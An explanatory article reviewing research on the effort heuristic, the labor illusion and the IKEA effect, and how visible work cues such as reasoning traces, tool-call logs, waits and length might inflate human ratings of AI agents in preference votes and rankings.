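# The effort heuristic and the labor illusion in human judgments of AI-produced work

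## What are the effort heuristic, the labor illusion and the IKEA effect?

People often rate work more highly when they believe that effort went into it. Researchers in psychology and marketing have named three forms of this tendency. The effort heuristic is the habit of judging the quality of work by how much effort its maker seems to have put in. The labor illusion is the extra value people place on a service when they can see the work being done, even if the result is identical. The IKEA effect is the extra value people place on a product because they helped to make it. All three names are older than today's AI chatbots, but the effects matter for AI because many people now rate what AI systems produce, companies use those ratings to rank and train the systems, and the systems show a lot on screen that looks like work.

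Suppose a programmer asks two coding agents (AI programs that edit and run code on their own) to fix the same bug in a web shop, which charges sales tax on the price before the discount. The quick agent changes one line and returns the fix within seconds, without comment. The slow agent takes eleven minutes. It posts a plan, then a log that grows to forty steps as it opens files, searches documentation and runs tests, then a three-page report. Both agents produce the same correct fix, character for character.

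The programmer now has to score the two fixes. Anyone who can read the code should give them the same score, because the fixes are identical. If the programmer were scoring the service as a whole, the quick agent should score higher, because it saved eleven minutes. But the programmer may see the other agent's forty steps as thoroughness, or as fumbling, since a one-line change should not need them. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, argue that what people infer from effort depends on which everyday theory they have in mind at the time: that good art takes effort, or that it takes talent. A programmer who holds the talent theory might well prefer the quick agent.

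### Whose effort, and how the judge learns of it

The effort heuristic is the tendency to think better of something after hearing that its maker put a lot of effort into it. For example, a shopper at a craft fair thinks better of a bowl on hearing that the potter spent a week on it, without having seen any of the work. Cho and Schwarz trace the idea to Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt (2004), whose experiments have a mixed replication record according to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Effort is a usable guide to quality when good work usually takes time and the result is hard to assess directly.

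The labor illusion also concerns the maker's effort, but here the judge watches that effort, or something that looks like it. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, started from a problem with self-service technology. A bank customer can see a teller count out notes but can't see a cash machine do it, and Buell and Norton suspected that customers value the machine's service less as a result. Their remedy was operational transparency, which Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, describe as "visually revealing operating processes to consumers". An everyday example is a travel site that replaces its progress bar with a running list of the airlines it is searching.

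The term "labor illusion" has two senses. Buell and Norton formally define it as the display itself, a representation of work that the customer sees while waiting. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which extends the idea to AI answers, uses it for the resulting rise in value, a sense that fits better with the other two effects. The word "illusion" doesn't mean that the work is fake in either sense. The travel site may really be searching those airlines, but the display adds value without adding anything to the list of flights.

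In the IKEA effect, people value a product more because they put their own effort into making it, so nobody has to report or display that effort to them. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named it in *The IKEA Effect* after the Swedish manufacturer whose furniture comes in pieces. Someone who has assembled a standard bureau may value it more than the same bureau bought assembled, even if the drawers are crooked. People may also like their own products because building can be fun or because they can adapt the product to their taste, but Norton and colleagues claim that labor alone can be enough. They connect the effect to effort justification, an older idea in psychology that people come to value a pursuit more as they put more effort into it.

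The three effects also have different proposed psychological mechanisms. In the effort heuristic, people infer quality from effort. For the labor illusion, Buell and Norton propose a mechanism closer to gratitude, in which customers who see a firm working for them feel they owe it something in return. The IKEA effect doesn't require an inference about another maker or gratitude toward one, because people are judging things they made themselves. These differences affect how ratings might be corrected. People should rely less on effort once they can see the quality directly, but gratitude or attachment to their own work could persist even if they knew everything about the product.

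### What an agent does and what its user sees

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools. The model only produces text, so developers connect it to software, usually called a harness, that detects requests for actions in that text and carries them out. A tool call is one of these actions, such as a web search, a file edit or a command. For instance, when the model writes a request to run a test, the harness runs the test and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model continues. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

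Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how users respond to them, has an Agent Mode where people give agents real jobs. Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls in one week, mostly commands, file writes and web searches, so a forty-step log would be long but not very unusual. The contrast between the quick and the slow agent also has some basis. In September 2026, Arena reported on 21 pairings of models with harnesses for coding and found that the choice of harness can change the cost considerably even when success rates are similar.

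Between actions, many agents also produce a reasoning trace: intermediate text that the model writes before its answer, and that the user may see in full, in summary or not at all. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, study agents that test websites by clicking and typing, and they write the record of a run as a sequence of triples,

(o₁, ρ₁, a₁), (o₂, ρ₂, a₂), …

where o is what the agent observes at a step, ρ its reasoning and a its action. The reasoning slot can be empty. An interface can show any of these columns and hide the rest, which means that two users may see very different amounts of work behind the same run.

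The visible output is therefore a poor measure of what the agent did. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorts each turn of an agent's run into kinds of action, such as planning, retrieving, interpreting and verifying, separately for the reasoning and for the visible messages and tool calls. When the researchers switched reasoning from off to low, the share of interpretation in the visible stream fell on all five sets of tasks. Agents had probably begun to interpret their tool results in the reasoning channel instead. To a user who cannot see that channel, the agent would seem to read its results less carefully, when it may be reading them more carefully.

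Designers of agent interfaces show the process so that users can oversee the agent. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) uses "process transparency" for the way an agent reveals its plans, actions, tool use and intermediate states. This is operational transparency with a different purpose, which is to let users follow the steps and find the one that went wrong. More detail does not always help them do this, and the paper cites earlier work in which extra execution detail made an agent's behavior harder to understand.

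### How a vote becomes a ranking and a training signal

People often rate AI output by blind preference vote, choosing between two outputs without knowing which models wrote them. The format became familiar through *Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 paper on the free website that grew into Arena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer before seeing the models' names. The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, where visitors can also declare a tie. It had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (2026), and it releases them openly. Most blind preference votes concern chatbot answers, but in Arena's Code Arena, the source of Chi and colleagues' data, people try out two websites built by anonymous coding agents and vote for one. Arena ranks general-purpose agents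 without pairwise votes, using signals that include approve and disapprove buttons and the praise or complaints in users' messages.

To turn votes into a ranking, Arena's *FAQ* explains, the company uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives every AI model a score s and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

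P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 0.4 means A wins about 60% of the time. The fitting procedure searches for the scores that best fit all the votes together.

The same formula is used in training. Developers can use preference votes to fit a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which of two outputs people will prefer, and then adjust the original model so that its outputs earn higher predicted scores. Chi and colleagues fitted a reward model on 20,160 pairs of websites that people had voted on. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, provides for sharing conversation data from tests of unreleased models with the companies that make them, to help them improve those models. Arena, then called LMArena, told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones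 they release. This is the company's own account of its importance, but the data-sharing policy makes it plausible.

The voting is "blind" in that voters don't know which model wrote an answer. They may still know how long the answer took, whether it appeared all at once, how much reasoning came before it and how much text it contains. Chen and colleagues point out that people who use the rankings treat the votes as judgments of the text.

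### Inflation, improvement and evidence

An effort cue is anything a rater can observe that suggests work was done, and inflation is a rise in a rating caused by such a cue while the output stays the same. If R(x, c) is the average rating that people give to output x when it comes with cue c, then

inflation = R(x, with the cue) − R(x, without it).

The comparison works only because x, the output, is the same in both terms. If the slow agent had used its forty steps to find a second fault, in the tax on gift cards, its fix would have been better and would have deserved a higher score. The comparison would then have involved two different x's.

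The case is harder when the rater cannot judge the output. Suppose the shop's owner, who does not read code, has to score the two fixes. Suppose also that, in the owner's experience, 90 out of 100 fixes with a passing test in the log turn out to be correct, against 70 out of 100 fixes without a log. The owner then has good reason to trust the slow agent's fix more, because the log is evidence of a quality the owner cannot see. In this pair, however, the quick fix is just as correct. If an experiment showed owners the same fix with and without the log, their scores would differ. The formula would count that gap as inflation, but the gap would not show that the owners had reasoned badly.

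Two further checks help separate evidence from show. The first is whether the cue goes with better work across many outputs. In the example, passing tests do, though the number of steps might not. The second is whether the cue still affects the rating once the rater has learned the quality some other way. Once the owner has been credibly told that both fixes are correct, the log provides no further evidence of correctness. If the owner still rates the slow agent's fix itself higher, the log is raising the rating without adding information about the fix.

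Rankings have no such built-in check. If one model's answers always come with a cue that adds 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale, the model will win about 60% of its votes against an equally good rival without the cue, and its fitted score will include the 0.4. Nobody could tell from the votes alone whether that 0.4 came from the cue or from better answers.

### Which display might set off which effect

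The slow agent gave its user four things that the quick agent did not: a wait, a plan showing its reasoning, a log of tool calls and a long report. The table pairs each with the effect it might trigger and a reason to expect no gain, or even a loss. These pairings are hypotheses, because the research that named the three effects dealt with human makers and simulated websites, and people may not give a language model the same credit.

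| Display | Effect it might trigger | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Effort heuristic: a long wait suggests a lot of work | Speed can suggest competence |
| Reasoning trace | Labor illusion while it unfolds; effort heuristic if the user sees only a note of how long it took | The text may reveal confusion or error |
| Tool calls | Labor illusion: the log resembles the travel site's list of airlines | Many steps for a small job can look clumsy |
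| Length | Effort heuristic: three pages suggest more work than one line | The reader pays for every page |

Waiting time is the most ambiguous of these, because a wait alone shows the user no work. Buell and Norton's proposal was about waits filled with visible work, which a spinning icon does not show. Chen and colleagues describe two opposing interpretations of response time, in which users may take a fast answer as a sign of fluency or a slow one as a sign of care. The designers of compar:IA leaned toward the first and expected slower answers to be judged less favorably. Chatbots add a further complication when they stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it. The user then watches the product itself appear, whereas the travel site's customers watched an animation beside it.

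Length causes a different difficulty, because making a report longer also changes the report. Whether its length can inflate a rating therefore depends on what the rater is rating. The three pages are a cue if the rater is rating only the one-line fix, but they are part of the output if the rating covers everything the agent delivered, and they may be useful to whoever maintains the shop next year.

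None of the four displays should produce the IKEA effect, which requires labor by the user. Agents do give users many chances to contribute labor. Arena observes that people typically begin by handing over a whole job and then, after the first response, take back control far more often than they give up more of it. A programmer who has corrected an agent five times has helped make the result and may like it better for that reason. An eleven-minute wait is also a burden on the user, but it doesn't contribute to the fix, so any fondness it produced would be a more general kind of effort justification.

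## How well does the evidence for the effort heuristic and the labor illusion hold up?

Evidence supports both effects, but only in narrower forms than their names suggest. When people compare two paintings side by side, they tend to prefer the one they have read took longer to make. A second research team replicated this result but could not clearly replicate the effect for a poem. People who have to wait for a travel website rate it more highly when they can watch it search, but there is weaker evidence that they prefer a displayed search to an instant answer. Either effect can also disappear or reverse. None of this evidence comes from studies of chatbots or AI agents.

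### Hours spent on a poem, two paintings and a piece of armor

Kruger and colleagues ran three experiments that varied only how long a work was said to have taken. In the first, participants read a poem, rated how much they liked it and how good it was, and estimated what a poetry magazine would pay for it. Some were told the poet had spent 4 hours on it, and others 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem higher and estimated a higher price. Both groups read the same text, so the difference came from the stated hours rather than the poem's quality.

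The second experiment used two paintings by the artist Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half of the participants read that *12 Lines* took 4 hours and *Big Abstract* took 26, and the other half read the reverse. Everyone rated each painting and then compared the two directly. Swapping the hours separates their effect from the appeal of the paintings themselves. Let a be how much more people like *12 Lines* when hours play no part, and let e be the extra liking that goes to whichever painting supposedly took longer. The average preference for *12 Lines* is then

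a + e, if participants think it took 26 hours,

a − e, if participants think it took 4 hours.

The difference between the groups is 2e whatever the value of a, so the two paintings don't have to be equally good. Participants preferred *12 Lines*, and thought it was worth more, when they believed it had taken longer to paint. When they believed *Big Abstract* had taken longer, they only tended to favor *Big Abstract*. We would expect this asymmetry if *12 Lines* was slightly more appealing to begin with.

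Some participants described themselves as art experts, and the stated hours of work influenced their judgments about as much as those of novices. Kruger and colleagues saw this as a sign that the heuristic is general. The result fits poorly with the idea that people rely on effort when they cannot judge the work, because experts should be better judges. But people who call themselves experts may not be, and a small study can easily miss a modest difference between two groups.

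For the third experiment, participants rated pictures of medieval arms and armor on a computer screen. Half of them read that the blacksmith had worked on the last piece for 110 hours, and half that he had worked on it for 15. Kruger and colleagues also varied the resolution of the picture, since a blurred picture hides the workmanship and leaves people with less to go on besides the hours. If R is the average rating, they expected that

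R(blurred, 110 h) − R(blurred, 15 h) > R(sharp, 110 h) − R(sharp, 15 h).

The ratings followed this pattern, rising overall with the longer hours and rising more when the picture was blurred. This is the most useful of the three results for anyone who relies on ratings, because it implies that effort should most sway raters who cannot inspect the work, like the shop owner who does not read code.

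*Do we overvalue the difficult?* (2003), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the experiments, highlights the same result and draws a lesson for the arts. It repeats Kruger and colleagues' example of the painter Jackson Pollock, whose critics complained that anyone could have made his pictures and whose defenders often replied that a single painting could take months. Both sides evidently thought the labor mattered. The post also predicts that people will overvalue difficult high culture and undervalue accessible work such as the sitcom *Seinfeld*. This prediction goes beyond the three experiments because it also depends on research about the effort audiences make to understand a work, which is closer to effort justification than to the effort heuristic.

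### What a second team found

In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the poem and painting experiments with participants from MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They replicated the painting result but not the poem result. When they revised the poem experiment and ran it again on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, the results were mixed.

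The replication did not include the armor experiment. FORRT's atlas lists no other replication of the 2004 work, so on that record the claim that people rely more on effort when quality is hard to judge still depends on the original experiment. FORRT warns that a missing entry means only that nobody has indexed an attempt. People often cite the armor result to explain when the heuristic applies, but it has been tested less than the heuristic itself.

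One plausible reason the paintings might work better than the poem is that every participant in the painting experiment could compare two numbers, 26 hours and 4 hours. A participant in the poem experiment saw only one number, and few people know whether 18 hours is long for a poem. In *The Duration Heuristic*, Yeung and Soman (2007) found a related pattern: people sometimes judge a service by how long it lasts instead of by what it contains. They argue that people are most likely to do this when the duration is easier to evaluate than the service's other features.

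Some participants may instead be giving the researchers the result they seem to want, since two contrasting numbers side by side make the purpose of the study fairly obvious. An experiment in which each participant rates two poems labeled with different hours of work could help decide between this account and the comparison account. Both predict that the missing effect would appear, so the experiment would need another group that sees two poems and a convincing reason to ignore the hours, such as a note that a computer assigned them at random. If the effect persisted in that group, it would look more like compliance, or a habit that people cannot switch off, than a sensible inference. The question has some practical importance because preference votes also show two outputs side by side.

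### When more effort counts against the work

Cho and Schwarz tested the role of two everyday theories about art, that good art takes effort and that it takes talent. One method was to give participants one of the theories outright. The other changed only the order of two questions, so that some participants judged the quality of the work first and others the talent of the artist. With either method, participants took high effort as a sign of high quality only when they had the effort theory in mind.

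The order of questions could have this effect because a question about talent changes how people interpret the hours spent on a work. An artist who needed a long time may look less gifted than one who needed an afternoon, and someone who has just thought about that is unlikely to count the long hours in the work's favor. This also matters for anyone who writes rating forms, since a form that asks "How capable is the maker?" before "How good is the result?" could get different answers from one that asks the same questions in the opposite order.

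Studies may disagree partly because some people believe good work comes from effort and others believe it comes from talent. Suppose half the participants hold the effort theory and rate a work 0.6 points higher when they hear it took longer, while the other half ignore the hours. The average rise is then 0.3 points, and a researcher needs about four times as many participants to detect 0.3 as to detect 0.6. If many poetry readers believe in talent, an experiment with poems would find a small and erratic effect even though many participants used the heuristic. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by asking participants which theory they hold.

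In some settings the effect may even reverse. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used twenty drawings from an earlier creativity test to study everyday creativity, which psychologists call "little-c" to distinguish it from professional accomplishment. They report an "effort-derogation effect", meaning that effort counted against the drawings. They point out that most earlier support for the heuristic came from professional work. A plausible explanation is that long hours suggest care when the object is a suit of armor and clumsiness when it is a quick sketch. If so, the fit between the effort and the size of the job matters more than the amount of effort.

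### Rewarding the maker instead of judging the work

Signs of effort can also raise a rating without changing anyone's opinion of the product. Morales (2005), in *Giving Firms an "E" for Effort*, found that consumers reward companies for extra effort in making or displaying products, even if the effort doesn't improve the products. She traced the reward to gratitude, and found that it disappeared when consumers saw the effort as an attempt to persuade them. Buell and Norton drew on this work when they used gratitude to explain the labor illusion.

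Chinander and Schweitzer (2003) used a harsher name, the input bias, for the misuse of information about what went into something when people judge the result. Calling it a bias implies that this information is useless for judging the result. That is true when a researcher has invented the number of hours worked, but outside the laboratory the information is sometimes useful.

Related research concerns *effort moralization*, the tendency to judge someone who works harder as a more moral person. *See me, judge me, pay me* tested this in a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected their data. The plan called for 700 participants, and the paper describes the effect as robust in judgments about work. This doesn't show that people think the work itself is better. But when raters can give only a single overall score, their respect for a hard worker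 may raise the score they give the work.

Many of the prices in this literature are hypothetical. Kruger and colleagues asked what a magazine would pay, and Buell and Norton asked about willingness to pay on a seven-point scale. *Struggle Premium* (2026), a study of how people value creative work made partly by AI, found that videos of the process and records of the time spent strongly influenced participants. It also relied on stated preferences. Participants showed little explicit preference for human work, but the effect on their stated willingness to pay was stronger. Its researchers call for tests with real transactions. Until such tests exist, it is safer to read these results as evidence about how people rate products than about what they would actually pay for the more laborious one.

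### Watching a travel site search

The evidence for the labor illusion starts with a fake travel website, for which Buell and Norton rebuilt the interface of a popular booking site under a different brand. They asked 266 people online to search for the same trip. Some got their results at once. The rest waited 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 seconds and saw either a plain progress bar or a progress bar with a changing list of the sites being searched and an animation of fares piling up. Everyone got the same flights at the same prices.

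Participants said whether the service was of high quality, whether they would want to use it, what they would pay for it and whether other people would approve of it. Buell and Norton averaged the answers into a score for perceived value from 1 to 7. The average score was 5.36 with the display and 4.96 without it. That gap is a little under half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far individual answers spread around their average), which is a respectable size for a change of waiting screen. Buell and Norton report similar results for the quality question alone, but all four questions were about the service, not the list of flights.

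Buell and Norton tested whether people liked the displayed search enough to give up an instant answer for it. In a laboratory, 118 people tried two travel sites that found the same flights, one instantly and the other after a wait, and then said which service they would choose. When the slower site displayed its search, 62% chose it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%.

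In these results, the display made people much more willing to put up with a wait. It is less clear whether most people prefer a displayed wait to no wait. If the groups were about equal in size, some 59 people saw the display and about 37 of them chose the slower site. A split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time even if people had no preference. Buell and Norton's main claim, that people can prefer a website with a longer wait, may well be right, but it depends on a fairly small majority in a fairly small sample.

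### Is it the wait, the information or the work?

A display of work tells people how much a website is doing, may make them less uncertain, and shows effort. Buell and Norton tried to separate these effects in an experiment with 143 people in five groups. Some participants saw no display but read beforehand that the website was about to search 100 sites, which were listed by name. If the display worked by informing people, the list should have worked nearly as well.

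| What participants experienced | Perceived value (1–7) | Perceived effort (1–7) | Average guess at sites searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant result | 4.76 | 5.07 | 19 |
| List of sites, then instant result | 4.97 | 5.13 | 25 |
| 30 seconds with a progress bar | 3.82 | 4.59 | 21 |
| List of sites, then 30 seconds with a progress bar | 4.49 | 4.75 | 53 |
| 30 seconds with the search on display | 5.13 | 5.50 | 28 |

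The silent wait did badly on both measures. Participants rated the effort of a site that took 30 seconds no higher than that of a site that answered at once. This suggests that a wait without a display does little to signal effort, at least on a travel site.

Most of the display's benefit came from offsetting the harm done by the silent wait. The displayed search scored 1.31 points above the silent wait but only 0.37 above the instant result. Buell and Norton report no test of the smaller gap, and given the spread of the answers, it could easily be chance. The comparison with the silent wait is also weak, because their statistics imply that only 18 people were in that group, compared with 39 who saw the display.

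People who read the list of sites and then waited guessed that the service had searched 53 sites, nearly twice the number guessed by people who watched the display, yet they valued the service less. Buell and Norton conclude that the display doesn't work by convincing people that more work was done, and this part of their case is persuasive. They also ruled out one form of the uncertainty explanation, since people who saw the display reported feeling no less uncertain than people who saw only a progress bar.

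The gratitude account has less support. Buell and Norton found that perceived effort correlated with gratitude, and gratitude with perceived value, as the account predicts. But participants rated the service's value before they answered the questions about effort and gratitude, so they may have adjusted those answers to match their earlier rating. One of the gratitude questions asked how positive people felt toward the company, which is close to asking again whether they liked its service. The list also raised perceived value over the silent wait, from 3.82 to 4.49, without a significant rise in perceived effort, so something other than effort must have contributed.

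A simpler possibility is that the wait feels shorter because a screen full of fares is more interesting to watch than a progress bar. None of the five experiments included an equally lively animation unrelated to searching, which would show how much of the gain comes from visible work and how much from having something to watch.

### Longer waits and more sites

In their paper on AI answers, Chen and colleagues repeat two common summaries of these experiments, that longer waits added no value once the work was on display and that the amount of work did not matter. The claim about waits is correct, and if anything too mild. In the first travel experiment, ratings generally fell as waits grew, and the display did not reliably change that decline. This was a fair test because Buell and Norton stretched or squeezed the animation to fit each wait, so a person who waited 60 seconds watched the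 same search as a person who waited 10, only more slowly.

Buell and Norton note that the benefit of the display began to shrink after 30 seconds on the travel site and after 15 on a dating site. They suggest that the limit depends on expectations, since people are used to slow flight searches. They also guess that Google users would be unhappy with a 30-second wait under any display, but less so if they could see what the search engine was doing.

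The claim about the amount of work needs more care. To test it, Buell and Norton had 116 people wait 30 seconds while the site supposedly searched either 3 other sites or 36, with or without the display. The number of sites appeared again with the results, as 15 fares from 3 sites or 433 from 36. The best fare was the same for everyone. Buell and Norton call this "actual labor", but the site was a simulation, so here too participants saw only a representation of work.

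The display raised perceived value from 4.46 to 4.89 on average. It also raised satisfaction and people's stated intention to use the service again. The number of sites had no significant effect, either by itself or on the size of the display's benefit. When the two versions were analyzed separately, though, the display's benefit was significant with 36 sites (0.69 points) but not with 3 (0.21 points).

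The experiment was too small to tell whether that difference is real. The display's benefit was 0.48 points larger with 36 sites, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points. The data are equally consistent with the number of sites making no difference and with the display helping a good deal more when there is more to show.

Participants also noticed much less of a difference than the twelvefold one the researchers had built in. People in the 36-site groups guessed that the site had searched about 13 others, while those in the 3-site groups guessed about 7, which is less than a twofold difference. It would therefore be more accurate to say that a difference people barely registered had no detectable effect than to say that the number of sites did not matter.

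In this experiment and the one with the list of sites, Buell and Norton also excluded a total of 33 people whose guesses at the number of sites were extremely high. People guessed after seeing the display, which affected their guesses, so excluding people on this basis could have made the groups slightly less comparable. There is no sign that this produced the main result, which also appeared in the first experiment without such exclusions, but it is another reason not to rely on small differences between the groups.

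### When the results are poor

The travel searches all ended in reasonably priced flights. For the last experiment, Buell and Norton wanted results that would disappoint some people, so they built a dating website called Perfect Match. In a laboratory, 280 participants ticked the traits they wanted in a partner. The site then supposedly found 127 possible matches nearby and chose the best. Some participants got their match at once, and others after 15 or 30 seconds. The display showed a counter running through the 127 candidates and each trait the participant had ticked.

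Everyone received the same invented profile and the same compatibility score of 96.4%, but the photograph varied. Buell and Norton chose attractive, average and unattractive faces from 40 pictures, using ratings from another group of people.

With an attractive photograph, the site scored 4.06 when it showed the display during a 15-second wait, 3.05 when it showed only a progress bar, and 3.34 when it answered instantly. With an unattractive photograph, the display lowered the score to 2.47 after 15 seconds, compared with 3.23 for the progress bar and 3.24 for an instant result. After 30 seconds with the display, the score fell to 2.10. For average photographs, none of the differences was significant.

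Buell and Norton interpret this to mean that the labor illusion has a limit, and that people blame a service that visibly tries hard and still fails. Failing after a careful search reflects worse on the service than failing without one, because it suggests that the service can't do any better. The evidence for this loss is also stronger than the evidence for the gain with attractive photographs. The drop below the instant result was statistically significant at both waiting times, while the rise above it was only marginal at 15 seconds and absent at 30.

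Participants who saw the display were told that the site was looking for the person who shared most of their hobbies and interests, while those who saw the progress bar were not. The display therefore included a promise as well as a show of work, and an unattractive match may have felt like a broken promise. Either way, the experiment shows that visible work does not add a fixed bonus to whatever result follows. When people can see that the result is poor, the display may do the service more harm than good.

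### A kitchen in which the food may have changed too

The largest figures in this literature come from real food service. In the 2017 version of their paper on operational transparency, Buell, Kim and Tsay report two field and two laboratory experiments. When customers and cooks could see each other, customer-reported quality rose by 22.2% and throughput time, roughly how long it takes to prepare an order, fell by 19.2%. The 22.2% should not be read as the size of the labor illusion.

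The drop in throughput time is a change in the service itself. Customers' impressions cannot make a cook faster. Buell, Kim and Tsay found that workers who could see their customers felt more appreciated, were more satisfied with their work and were more willing to exert effort. The food may therefore have been better as well as quicker. If x is a meal cooked out of sight and x′ is a meal cooked in view, the total gain has two parts:

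R(x′, seen) − R(x, unseen) = [R(x′, seen) − R(x′, unseen)] + [R(x′, unseen) − R(x, unseen)].

The first bracket measures inflation by comparing the same meal with and without the view of the kitchen, and the second measures improvement by comparing two different meals under the same conditions. A customer survey in a working cafeteria measures only their sum, so if the cooks did make better meals, the illusion is smaller than 22.2%.

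The laboratory studies give some evidence for the first part. Customers who watched the work perceived more effort, appreciated the employees more and valued the service more, which fits the gratitude explanation from the travel site. But kitchen staff also respond to being watched. The simulated travel site had no staff, so its display could change only customers' opinion of the service, which rose by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

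## Do people credit a machine with effort?

People credit AI systems with some effort, but much less than they credit a person who wrote the same words. Labeling a story as AI-written can lower readers' estimates of the effort behind it several times as much as it lowers their ratings of the story. It is less certain that lower perceived effort causes the lower ratings, because the label also makes the writing seem less authentic. The evidence comes from chatbot stories, campaign slogans and news articles. None of it involves AI agents, and most of it compares AI with a human, whereas someone rating agents usually compares two AI systems.

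### Why a machine's effort might not count

The 2004 experiments behind the effort heuristic concerned a poet, a painter and a blacksmith. The hours they worked were meaningful because a person's time is limited and they chose to spend it on the work. An AI model gives up nothing by running longer, and slowness in a machine can look like a fault, as it would in a calculator that took a minute to add two numbers. A rater may therefore think that an AI model makes no effort, or may accept that it does a great deal of work but not see this as a sign of care or skill.

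These doubts concern different steps in the rater's reasoning. Suppose that a display, such as the slow agent's forty-step log, raises the rater's estimate of effort by k points, and that each extra point of estimated effort adds w points to the rating. The inflation that runs through effort is then

inflation = k × w.

k is close to zero if people think machines cannot make an effort, and w is close to zero if they think a machine's effort has no bearing on quality. Either would remove the inflation. If visible labor suggests that the machine is struggling, w might be negative, which would turn the inflation into a loss.

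The travel-website experiments suggest that k can be above zero for a machine. Buell and Norton's participants rated the site's effort somewhat higher when they watched it search than when it answered at once. They may have been thinking of the company's staff, but they still treated effort as something a website could show.

### The same slogans from a professional and from software

In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) tested the effect of an AI label on nationally representative panels, with 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants helped choose a slogan for a campaign to get people to drink more water. They all rated the same three slogans for creativity and persuasiveness on scales from 1 to 5. About half read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the rest read that AI-powered marketing software had.

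The AI label lowered both ratings of the slogans by a small amount, about 0.09 points or 0.11 standard deviations, in the two countries combined. In the American sample alone, neither drop was statistically significant. The label had a larger effect on people's trust in the maker's ability to write a creative or persuasive slogan. That trust fell by about 0.38 points, more than three times the drop in slogan ratings when both are measured in standard deviations.

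"Effort" in the paper's subtitle refers to the raters' own effort. Nikolova and colleagues did not ask how much work people thought had gone into the slogans, so the experiment cannot show whether perceived effort explains the lower ratings. At the end, participants could suggest their own slogan. About 26% did, and the AI label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points. Most of the reduction came from the Dutch sample, although the difference between the countries could be due to chance. In a summary for the Brookings Institution, *When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers caution that participants judged output with an AI label and never worked with an AI system.

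Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by AI or by a human. Readers spent as long on it under either label, so there was no sign that the AI label made them less careful raters. The AI label lowered their assessments of the story, but it did not change how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to finish reading it. This held even for the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Unlike the prices in most effort experiments, these choices had real consequences for the participants, so a lower rating need not mean people will give up less for the work.

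### What happened when researchers asked about effort

Heimstad, Wien and Gaustad (2025) did ask about the maker's effort. In *Machine heuristic in algorithm aversion*, they attribute part of the gap between AI-labeled and human-labeled work to people's tendency to credit AI with less effort and less creativity. But someone who thinks software is uncreative has a reason to rate its work lower, however much effort they think went into it.

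In *The Algorithm Discount*, Rix, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied news articles using choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people choose between versions of a product and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature counts. Among 421 respondents, how much less people valued an article made by an algorithm depended partly on their beliefs about the love and effort in a product, their curiosity about such products, and the type of article. Effort is therefore part of the explanation, but it is paired with love, which is closer to sincerity than to hours worked. A reader could think an algorithm had done a great deal of work on an article and still find no love in it.

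*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set of label experiments and allows a closer look at effort. Its 16 experiments on creative writing had 27,491 participants. In most, people read a short text written by ChatGPT. Some were told that an AI had written it, and others that a person had, usually "a participant in a prior study". The human label therefore didn't suggest much skill or fame, but the AI label still lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2% across the experiments, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

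Three of the 16 experiments, with 9,002 participants between them, included a question about how much effort had gone into the text. One used prose stories in first-person and third-person versions. For the third-person stories, the AI label lowered perceived effort by 1.23 points from a baseline of about 5, according to the paper's *Online Appendix*. Rated quality fell by only 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. Readers thus credited the AI with considerably less effort, though still some.

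Participants may have been crediting the model itself, the people who built it, or whoever wrote the request, and a single question about effort cannot show which. The last of the 16 experiments dates from June 2024, and people's ideas about what an AI does before it answers may have changed since then.

### Is it really authenticity?

Dolan (2026) reported in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that perceived authenticity, roughly how genuine the writing seems, best explained the lower ratings. The abstract of *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* also presents authenticity as the mechanism. The detailed results support effort as an explanation more than these summaries suggest.

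Raj and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides the label's effect on a rating into a part that runs through some third measure and a remainder:

total effect = a × b + c.

Here a is how much the AI label changes the third measure, such as perceived effort. The slope b is how much the rating rises with each extra point of that measure, among readers who saw the same label. The remainder c is the part of the label's effect that the measure does not account for. If c is close to zero, the measure can statistically account for the whole penalty. For the quality of the third-person stories, the appendix gives these figures:

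| Possible explanation | Change under the AI label (a) | Quality points per point (b) | Part through this measure (a × b) | Remainder (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived effort | −1.229 | 0.363 | −0.446 | +0.233 |
| Perceived authenticity | −0.440 | 0.462 | −0.203 | −0.010 |

Each row adds up to the same total penalty, −0.213. Authenticity accounts for almost exactly that amount. Effort accounts for more than twice as much, so the remainder in that row is positive, which means that among readers who credited the story with equal effort, those who thought an AI had written it rated it higher.

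Readers may be more lenient toward an AI once they have allowed for its lower effort. The comparison may instead pick out unusual readers. Most people assume that an AI makes little effort, so a reader who scores its effort as high as a person's may have been especially impressed by the story, and would rate it highly without being lenient toward machines.

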